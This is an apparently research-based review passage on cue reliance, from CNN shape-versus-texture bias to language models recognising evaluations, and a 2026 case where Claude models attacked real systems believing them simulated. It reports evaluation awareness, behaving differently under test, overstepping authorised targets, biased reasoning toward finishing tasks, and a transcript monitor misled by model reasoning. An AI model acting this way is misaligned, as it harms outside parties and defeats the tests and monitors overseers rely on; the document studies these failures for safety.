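Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the texture in the conflict images often included color and pieces of outline. It also covered both the object and the background, which probably made it more available than the shape. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

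Burgert and colleagues used ordinary photographs instead and suppressed one feature at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into squares and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up smaller parts. They suppressed texture by smoothing out fine detail while mostly preserving the edges. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

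| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with basic training much more than smoothing texture did. The shuffled squares still contained the texture, so this is good evidence that texture alone was not enough to classify most photographs, although the new edges between the squares may also have lowered accuracy.

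The small loss from smoothing is weaker evidence about bias. A network that can recognize an object by either shape or texture will lose little accuracy when one is weakened, but it may still follow the texture when the two disagree. Burgert and colleagues' results could therefore be correct without contradicting those of Geirhos and colleagues.

### How much damage is equal damage?

The loss of accuracy also depends on how badly each alteration damages the image. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while a six-by-six shuffle left about 18% of the shape. These percentages come from different scales, so they cannot be compared directly, but the shape test may have been more severe.

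Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on a single scale. They extracted simple visual features from each image without using a neural network and calculated how distinct the categories were:

$$J = \frac{\text{spread between categories}}{\text{spread within categories}}, \qquad D = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

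A damage score $D$ of 0 means the categories are as distinct as before, and a score of 0.5 means half of the separation is gone. The researchers compared blurring, which reduces texture, with warping, which disrupts shape. At similar damage scores, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape.

Jiang and colleagues present this as a correction to the unmatched comparison, but they also changed both alterations, replacing edge-preserving smoothing with a blur and shuffled squares with warping. In their pilot test, before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. Much of the reversal may therefore come from the new alterations. Blurring also softens edges, so some of its effect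 may be due to lost shape. Applying the matching to Burgert and colleagues' original alterations would show how much difference it makes.

### Counting the answers

Conflict images have problems too. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that one cue nearly hides the other in some of Geirhos and colleagues' images. In one, for example, a keyboard disappears under elephant skin. People asked to name the texture in these images agreed with each other much less than people asked to name the shape.

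They also criticize the standard score,

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ and $n_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of answers that match each cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The score ignores every answer that matches neither cue, and there are many of these. The standard procedure considers only a small set of labels, and with it CNNs on average named the shape in 20% of the images and the texture in 30%, so the claim that they follow texture rests on about half of their answers. When Kim and colleagues counted a network's first choice among all the ImageNet labels, the figures fell to 4% and 21%.

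Kim and colleagues made a new set of images that show either a shape or a texture, using categories that both people and networks could recognize. Their score depends on how high the correct label ranks among all the network's possible answers. A texture preference of 0.5 favors neither cue. ResNet-50 scored 0.77 on the old conflict images and 0.49 on the new ones. Because each new image contains only one cue, the 0.49 reflects how well ResNet-50 recognizes each cue alone. This is closer to a measure of how strong the evidence from each cue is than of which cue the network chooses when the two conflict.

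| Method | What it measures | Result for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict images | Which cue the answer follows when the two disagree | Texture |
| Suppression | Accuracy lost when one cue is damaged and the other can replace it | Local shape matters most |
| Suppression at matched damage | The same, with damage estimated on one scale | Texture matters more |
| One cue per image | How well the network recognizes each cue alone | About equal |

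The training data also affect which cues a network needs. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 separately on several kinds of images and repeated their suppression tests. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, those trained on medical images depended more on color, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Land-cover types such as fields and residential areas often differ more in surface pattern than in outline, so relying on texture may be desirable for these images.

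## Evaluation cues: what tells a model that it is being tested

An image classifier relies on one cue over another to identify what a picture shows. A language model's prompt also contains cues about the model's own situation, including whether someone is testing it. Developers test models before release on the assumption that they will behave the same way in ordinary use, or "deployment". If a model recognizes a test and behaves differently because of it, the result may not predict its behavior in deployment. A model can also mistake real use for a test, for example by taking a real computer system for a simulation.

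Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use, and an evaluation cue is a feature of the input that suggests a test. Some cues are part of the situation itself, such as an implausible coincidence or stakes far too high for the job. Others are surface features, such as lettered answer options, familiar benchmark wording or a line of metadata. Many tests contain both kinds, so a model that recognizes a test could be relying on either.

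Relying on a prompt's surface features is often reasonable. Suppose one conversation in 20 is a test, and lettered options appear in 60% of tests but only 1% of ordinary requests. A prompt with lettered options then has a 76% chance of being a test, regardless of its content. The cue fails when a prompt's layout doesn't match its purpose, for example when a student pastes in a homework quiz or a tester writes a casual message.

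### How well models recognize a test

The 2025 baseline is *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues). *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine leading models in that study judged 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and that the best model rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83). *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human AUC as about 0.92.

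Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models and different transcripts. Each of 12 models read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, for instance whether its purpose was to get a task done or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. On 746 transcripts, AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best in its family. Because the transcripts differ from those of 2025, the AUCs are not directly comparable with the older ones. All 12 models date from March 2026 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 may well do better.

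The models responded partly to the style of the replies. Every model that judged real coding sessions rated Claude Opus 4.5's the least test-like. To find out why, Li and colleagues kept only the first message from each user. With the original reply attached, the Opus sessions had the lowest average score for test-likeness, 0.57, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.4's. When the judging models wrote their own replies instead, the requests from Opus users had the highest score of the six groups, 0.49. So these requests looked slightly more like tests than the others, but Claude's way of replying outweighed that.

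Models also differ in which cue they give more weight. In GDPval, a benchmark of practical office work, one prompt for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet includes the sentence "We will also grade your final message." Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated that sentence as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 called the task practical and pointed out that people review real work too.

Smaller models seem to rely more on surface features. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports an experiment in which six small models judged whether a text came from a test and explained why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, 90–96% of the explanations cited layout or artificial-looking content, such as mock websites. In the two largest models, 60–66% did, and about a third cited a remembered benchmark or inferred somebody's purpose. The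 cues the models cited may not be the ones that determined their answers. Rewriting the prompts to sound like real work changed the verdict 48% of the time on average, but the rewrites also added false signs of real use, such as realistic names, so the changes can't be attributed solely to removing signs of a test.

### Ordinary requests in exam layout

Researchers also look for test recognition in a model's activations. They often train a probe to distinguish activations on benchmark questions from those on chat messages, but the probe could succeed by detecting layout alone. Devbunova tested this possibility on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying a prompt's source and format independently.

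The benchmark questions came from three standard collections. The ordinary prompts were opening messages from real chatbot conversations, similar in length to the questions. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable messages as exam questions, for example with four answer options. For test material in an informal format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark. The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and ordinary messages. A second probe learned from all four groups, so layout no longer distinguished tests from ordinary messages.

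| Prompts | Standard probe: share classed as tests | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary messages | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary messages rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines of MuTual dialogues | 0% | 100% |

The standard probe classified almost all the messages rewritten in an exam layout as tests. It rarely classified messages as tests when DeepSeek made them formal and academic but kept them free-form. So the probe was responding to the exam layout rather than the tone.

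That result is convincing for this one model, though it is debatable whether the probe was wrong. Once a request is turned into a four-option question, its text may no longer show that a real user asked it, and a person would probably take it for an exam question too. This also makes the 7.2% hard to interpret. If the purpose is not visible in the text, the second probe must have used some other trace of where the prompt came from, perhaps DeepSeek's way of writing exam questions. The second probe also classed every opening line from a MuTual dialogue as a test, even though these lines leave out the task and so don't look like tests.

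The probe may have learned to recognize the four datasets, since its training and test prompts came from the same ones. Because a model's activations have thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate any two distinct groups from two others. Devbunova could check this by training a probe on a meaningless pairing, such as benchmark questions and ordinary messages against the other two groups. If that probe did as well, success would not require any notion of a test. There is already some reason for doubt, because when Devbunova ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, neither classed any as a test.

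As with any probe, these figures show what Llama's activations contain, not whether the model treats exam questions and chat messages differently.

### Probes that disagree, and a model that marks tests

A probe's score also depends on the wording used to contrast a test with ordinary use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing ordinary use, added them to identical tasks, and built a probe from each of the 36 pairs. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, scores rose with model size for one pair (a correlation of 0.94) and fell for another (−0.82), though the two pairs differed only in how they announced ordinary use. Differences between the models explained 0.8% of the variation in scores. Two earlier papers had disagreed about whether larger models show more evaluation awareness. Noël could reproduce either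 trend by choosing the wording, so a score from a single wording cannot show which model is more aware.

Probe scores are also poor predictors of what a model will write. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six open models, and each separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 at its best layer. On 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, the correlation between the probe's score and signs of awareness in the model's output stayed below 0.19, which is close to what random directions gave. About 94% or more of the outputs showed no such signs, which left little for the probes to predict.

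In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to an answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. They did this by fine-tuning it on invented documents about a family of models, called X100, that behave this way. Further training removed most mentions of tests from the model's written reasoning. The table shows how often § appeared.

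| Prompts | No system prompt | Told it is an X100 model | Also told this is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0% | 5% | 94% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 0% | 3% | 94% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with tools) | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 8% | 15% | 62% |

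The model marked exam questions almost every time and harmful requests almost never, even though those requests came from well-known safety benchmarks. That fits Devbunova's result, but it doesn't prove that models fail to notice safety tests. Donnelly and colleagues kept only the test examples where the sign already appeared, so their training may have tied the sign more closely to exam questions. The original Qwen model had mentioned a possible evaluation in 14% of its HarmBench responses. The sign also stayed rare on AgentHarm even when the prompt announced an evaluation, so a missing sign does not always mean that the model missed the cue.

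### Notes that change refusals

Researchers can test whether models act on evaluation cues by adding a cue to a request and leaving the request itself unchanged. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) did this with 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. They tested four open models: Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Sarvam-M. The prompts came in five versions, which all began "You are a helpful AI assistant", and four of them added a note.

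| Content of the note | Change in refusals, harmful requests | Change in refusals, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| This is a formal AI safety evaluation, scored by a red team | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information as a configuration tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Responses are logged, and an AI safety team reviews them for compliance with usage policies | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| Responses are logged for service quality and product improvement | +2.5 | +0.4 |

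Each figure is the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, when a note is added to the same requests, averaged over the four models and six languages. So with the first note, the models refused about 14 more of every 100 harmful requests. The figures do not measure how often a model recognizes an unannounced test.

The first two notes carry the same information, but the plain sentence changed refusals by almost five points more than the tag did. As with claims in text and speech, the form of the information affects how much influence it has.

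Garg and colleagues compare the two logging notes to separate the effect of evaluation from that of monitoring. Neither note contains the words "test" or "evaluation". Mentioning the safety team's review raised the refusal rate by 4.6 points on average, with an increase in all 24 combinations of model and language. However, that note also reminds the model of the usage policies, which could make it more careful even if it did not treat the note as a sign of a test. A note that mentions the policies but not logging or review would show how much of the effect comes from the reminder.

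Part of the effect was general caution, since the first note raised refusals of harmless requests by 1.1 points in English and 4.5 points in the Indian languages. The researchers did not test the largest models. They switched off the reasoning mode in the two models that had one, so the notes changed behavior without the models first reasoning in writing about being tested.

### Saying it and acting on it

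Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. That count can fall while recognition improves. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.5% of the evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

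Researchers disagree about whether a model's remarks about being tested affect what it does next. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) selected the 55 harmful prompts that provoked the most such remarks from a safety benchmark and collected 500 responses to each from Qwen3-32B.

| What the response said about a test | Share of responses | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 35% |
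| The user is testing my abilities | 10% | 43% |
| The user is testing my limits | 11% | 80% |
| Both | 7% | 54% |
| A test, with no purpose given | 4% | 77% |

Responses that mentioned testing were more often refusals, but the rate depended heavily on what the model thought the test was for. Some prompts provoke more refusals than others, so Zhuang and Aranguri also compared responses to the same prompt. Qwen complied 57% of the time when it thought the user was testing its abilities and 25% when it thought the user was testing its limits. A single count of "awareness" combines these two groups.

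They then inserted sentences of both kinds into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 sentences shifted compliance in the expected direction, and one pair produced a difference of 21.9 points. But the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The ability sentences lowered compliance according to its results section, but lowered refusals according to its discussion.

Knecht and colleagues (2026), cited by Donnelly and colleagues, inserted or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of eight open models. The models were answering questions about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics, and their answers changed little, if at all. A remark inserted a third of the way through the reasoning had almost no effect, but one inserted at the very start made answers to political questions noncommittal about 11 percentage points more often. This suggests that the models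 settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

The two sets of results are partly compatible. Most of the effect on safety questions in Knecht and colleagues' experiments came from Qwen3-32B, the same model that Zhuang and Aranguri used. Knecht and colleagues' safety questions also rarely produced unsafe answers, so there was little room for a remark to make the answers safer, whereas Zhuang and Aranguri chose prompts that often drew harmful answers. But Qwen3-32B is not the only exception, since Zhuang and Aranguri report that Aranguri and Bloom earlier traced a change in Kimi K2.5's compliance to the remark itself.

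A cue in the prompt could also cause both the model's remark about being tested and its refusal. The remark would then predict refusals without causing them, and deleting it would change little. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off Qwen's reasoning just before such a remark, the model wrote a similar one anyway 66% of the time. In a correlational comparison of about 32,000 responses from six models, the framing of the prompt predicted refusals more reliably than remarks about testing did.

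### Steering a model away from "test"

Researchers can also try to suppress recognition itself by steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations while it answers. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Python type hints (optional labels for the data in a program) more often in tests than in ordinary use. Steering with a direction taken from the original model, before this training, made the trained model write code in tests as it would in ordinary use. This shows that steering can suppress a response to evaluation cues, though in this case the researchers had created the response themselves.

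Refusals are harder to study this way, because a direction that represents "test" may overlap with one that produces refusals. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) investigated this overlap in the reasoning model QwQ-32B in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning, and held 5,000 of them at the average level they had shown in the other sentences. Across QwQ-32B and three versions of another model, OLMo 3, the share of responses that mentioned testing fell from 13–52% to at most 1.4%.

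QwQ-32B also refused less often, even in responses that did not mention a test. The loss of remarks about testing explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. About half came from the neurons' direct effect on refusal. For example, one neuron promoted the words "refuse" and "avoid", while another promoted "test" and "testing". The remaining 40% or so might reflect less silent recognition of the test, since a probe for such recognition also gave lower scores. However, Noël's results are a reason not to rely on a single probe of this kind.

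If an evaluator steers a model away from "test" and the model then complies with more harmful requests, the steering may have weakened its refusals rather than revealed how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Making tests look real

Testers can instead remove the evaluation cues without changing the model. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish cues in the task, such as a chance to sabotage safety research, from cues in the environment, such as an obviously fake tool response. They ran their tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the user and the computer system for the model under test. They modified Petri to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, more realistically.

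To isolate the effect of the environment, the researchers took tasks from real Claude Code sessions at the institute and ran them again in the simulation. Three Claude models then saw pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to pick out the simulated one. The best model was right 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than chance. When the simulated sessions contained sabotage scenarios, all three recognized them as tests more reliably, often because the stakes were high.

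Style may partly explain the near-chance result. All the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judging model had produced its own simulated sessions. Li and colleagues found that how real a transcript looks depends partly on which model wrote it.

Souly and colleagues argue that cues in the task may do less harm than cues in the environment. If the same task came up in real use, it would arouse the same suspicion, so the test would still represent real behavior. This argument holds only if such tasks do come up in real use, and the researchers acknowledge that models probably don't do much high-stakes work yet.

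Later models still detect the simulation. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model critique each step of a Petri simulation and choose the most realistic version. They then asked the tested model whether the simulation or a real transcript looked more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the simulation half the time.

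| Model | Standard simulation judged more realistic | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

For coding tests, they also ran the models inside the real software that connects them to a user's computer. This raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21%, but raised the other models' rates by no more than three points. When the researchers recreated real coding tasks, so that nothing in the task could reveal the test, even the best single method stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. These models could evidently still find cues in the environment.

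Greater realism also changed what the tests measured, because blatant wrongdoing is an evaluation cue and also provokes some of the behavior under study. In the cruder scenarios, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator. In the realistic versions, which lacked that provocation, it raised concerns through normal channels instead. Sonnet 4.6 became more likely to go along with harm hidden in routine work. A change in behavior after such a revision may therefore result from the new scenario rather than from the model failing to recognize the test.

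Testers can avoid much of the simulation by replaying recorded sessions. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two methods for doing this. LURE adds a test prompt to the end of a real session. OpenAI's method removes users' identities from real conversations and has a new model continue them, and it produced signs of evaluation awareness about as often as real traffic did. But recorded sessions probably contain few opportunities for something like sabotage, so a tester studying it would have to add one, and the addition could itself become an evaluation cue.

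## A case from 2026: the prompt said simulation, the environment said otherwise

In 2026, several Claude models treated other people's computer systems as part of an exercise. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's systems. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. This accidentally created a conflict experiment, in which the prompt indicated a simulation but much of what the models observed indicated real systems.

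### Four models, one false statement

The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning had noted that PyPI "smells like the REAL internet" and that, if so, publishing there would be a real attack and unacceptable. One step later, it dropped this conclusion. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model did not recognize the organizations that vouched for the websites' identity, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. The organizations and the date were both genuine. The date probably looked wrong because the model's training data ended earlier. If so, its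 memory was another source that supported the prompt.

An unreleased research model of similar ability lost access to its assigned target when the target shut down automatically. It then used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that the network was a sealed replica. It broke into an outside system, then recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

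Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It wrote that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the site was reachable. When Anthropic later questioned the model at various points in the run, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system.

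An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command to end it did not work. It tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it entered an outside party's system, which it mistook for part of the exercise, though it never called its environment simulated.

### The same outputs, read alone

To find out whether the models could recognize signs of a real system, Anthropic showed individual tool outputs from each model's runs to fresh copies of that model, without the rest of the transcript. For the research model, the comparison covers only the period when it was testing its environment.

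| Model | Outputs a fresh copy read as real | Outputs the model itself labeled real during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Research model | 66% | 31% |

During the run, Mythos 5 described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address whether another 27% were. The fresh copies had been asked directly, which accounts for some of the gap. They also had neither the prompt nor the history of the run, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the history.

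Some of the gap would be reasonable for a model told it was in a simulation. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each output is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. If the outputs were independent, seven would reverse the odds, since $2^7 = 128$. But they are not independent, because a good enough replica would produce all of them. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a few convincing websites should not have persuaded the model that it was on the real internet. A replica of most of the internet, with working payment pages and security companies that scan new software, is much less plausible.

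Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as evidence of this accumulated. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether they might. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. About 180 actions later, about 15% did, and almost none did when the package went online. The share rose to about 30% only after software replaced the history of the run with a summary for the second time.

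One possible cause is that Mythos 5 began to treat its own writing as a source. By the middle of the run, it had written many times in the transcript that everything was simulated. Language models give repeated claims too much weight, as Schuster and colleagues found with duplicated tables, and GPT-5.5 stuck to its earlier answers more when they appeared as its own turns. The partial recovery after the second summary fits this explanation, but there was no such recovery after the first.

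### Changing what the model saw

Anthropic also edited the transcripts, restarted the models from the edited point and counted what they did next. In one experiment, it restarted Mythos 5 when the model was about to commit to publishing the package. With the original transcript, Mythos 5 reasoned that the target might be real in about 11% of restarts. Adding signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, raised that to about 88%. The model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of restarts with or without the edit. In one restart it wrote that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

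When asked afterwards, the model acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in 17% of restarts with the added signs, 10% with no edit and 3% with added signs of a simulation. The samples were small, so the difference between 10% and 17% could be due to chance.

Mythos 5 did change its actions when one line in a tool output stated that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulated service. It never went ahead with the upload by its original route, and in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. The line was stronger evidence than the earlier edits, and it also differed in form because it stated the conclusion in words, while the certificate details required an inference. In experiments with images, text that stated the answer also tended to be the stronger evidence. Here, though, the model had already drawn much of the inference from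 the certificates without changing its actions.

The research model's decision to stop was hard to reproduce. When restarted from the moment it recognized the real company, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of restarts, and it never did so when a fictional name replaced the company's. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, half of such runs would still be going after about 120 actions. When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model backed away every time.

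Opus 4.7 already called its target real, and more evidence of that made no difference. Evidence about permission did.

| Edit to the transcript | Opus 4.7 acts against the real company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company has existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

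After the notice, most of the remaining activity was reading, such as browsing public pages. Mythos 5 also responded to a reminder of which systems were in scope, but the effect wore off quickly. It stopped in 90% of restarts when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

### Prompt, task or indifference

A model that relies too heavily on its prompt would keep calling the real internet a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. In July, Anthropic largely explained the incidents this way. It described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and called the models' false belief arguably reasonable. In September, Anthropic revised that account. It now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

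Reliance on the prompt is still a plausible part of the explanation, but it leaves much unexplained. Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 had also been told that they had no internet access, and neither relied on the idea of a simulation to justify its actions. Mythos 5 also concluded that it was in a simulation when its prompt had not said so. In a separate incident in July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute's system prompt, published in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes a capture-the-flag competition and mentions neither a simulation nor a lack of internet access, yet Mythos 5 called the real people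 it targeted "personas". The word "competition" may have suggested an artificial setting. Anthropic also notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model may be inclined to assume it is in one before it reads any prompt.

The second explanation is that the models interpreted evidence in whichever way let them finish the task. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the software developer it had targeted was real. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file showing that the developer's project used an AI coding assistant, but a human developer would be just as likely to use one. The researchers cataloged 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. The research model's behavior also fits this explanation. When it saw only unambiguous evidence that its environment was real, it left the real systems alone but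 always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. When Anthropic gave it a way to end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target.

Anthropic also compared the final Mythos 5 with a version trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, the final model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. This is some evidence of a link between biased reasoning and task completion, but the final model's training also penalized unnecessary questions, which could have contributed to the difference.

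But in all these exercises, the prompt or the competition setting suggested the same conclusion that let the model continue, so the direction of the errors cannot show which influence led to them. A better test would give a model a task that it can complete only if a system is real, and tell it in the prompt that everything is simulated. A model that relies on the prompt should then underestimate the evidence that the system is real, and one that favors finishing should overestimate it. Rerunning the original exercises without the sentence about internet access would also help. The edits that Anthropic describes do not include removing that sentence.

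Indifference to whether the environment was real would explain why Mythos 5 acted the same way after its stated view had changed. It never systematically tested its environment, and in five places in its reasoning it set the question aside because the next step would work either way. None of those steps was harmful. Järviniemi and colleagues found an even larger gap between what the model said and what it did. They restarted their incident with simulated tools and added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of the run, such as that the developer was outside the authorized targets. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three of 25.

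Complete indifference doesn't explain Mythos 5's behavior, however, because an indifferent model would have had no reason to abandon the upload after one explicit line or to look for a simulated alternative. Mythos 5 seems to have needed near-certainty before stopping but to have accepted weak arguments for continuing. A biased reading of the evidence and a high tolerance for possible harm together explain its actions better than reliance on the prompt does. Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It identified the company correctly but never checked whether it had permission.

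### A monitor that followed the reasoning

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. In one of its systems, a Claude model reviews transcripts after the fact, reading both the written reasoning and the actions. This system flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the system flagged about 50%.

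In this removal experiment, the monitor performed better without the model's reasoning. The actions contained enough information to raise the alarm, but the monitor accepted the explanation that came with them. Removing the reasoning would not work in every case, because the monitor caught the research model only because that model's reasoning described the harm. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior in these tests.

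### Without a control group

These incidents show that a capable model can write down the correct interpretation of its situation, discard it and act on the wrong one for hours. They cannot show how often this happens, because Anthropic found them by searching for harm, first in about 141,000 transcripts and later in about 481 million. A run in which a model noticed the open connection and left it alone would not have counted as an incident. The incidents also don't show which model behaves best, because each model faced a different task and different evidence. In July, Anthropic noted that the most recent of the three models then under review was the only one to stop. It warned that this was not a controlled comparison, and the 5.5% figure from the later restarts justified that caution.

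Restarting different models from the same point gives a fairer comparison. When restarted from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the upload, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine Claude models compared. The newer Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 always declined. But Opus 5 almost never declined when restarted from the research model's transcript, so the ranking depends on the situation. In each comparison, all but one of the models were continuing from another model's actions.

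Complete reruns avoid that problem. In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. But in every harmful run, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. This time it was right, so the runs cannot show what it would do on the real internet.

Anthropic has given METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, initial eight-week access to transcripts and staff so that METR can conduct its own investigation. METR appears to have published no findings on the incidents by early December 2026. Its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI speeds up research at the company.

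## How overseers can detect reliance on a cheap source

An overseer can look for an unwanted dependence by changing the model's sources one at a time and checking whether its answers change. The overseer can do this before the dependence causes harm, whereas Anthropic found its models' mistakes by searching old transcripts for harm.

The overseer starts by listing every channel that could carry the answer. For a coding task, these might be the problem statement, the starter code, the comments, the visible tests, the file names, the project's history, a metadata field and the model's memory of similar problems. The overseer then varies each channel alone, makes pairs of channels disagree, removes each channel in turn, and compares the results. Eight channels make 28 pairs, so the overseer can sensibly begin with those that set an intended channel against a suspicious one. Testing the model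 on newly written problems is the closest the overseer can get to removing the memory channel.

Every change needs a control, as in the X-ray swaps. If the overseer changes the value in a metadata field, a suitable control is to reformat the field without changing its value.

### Four versions of one task

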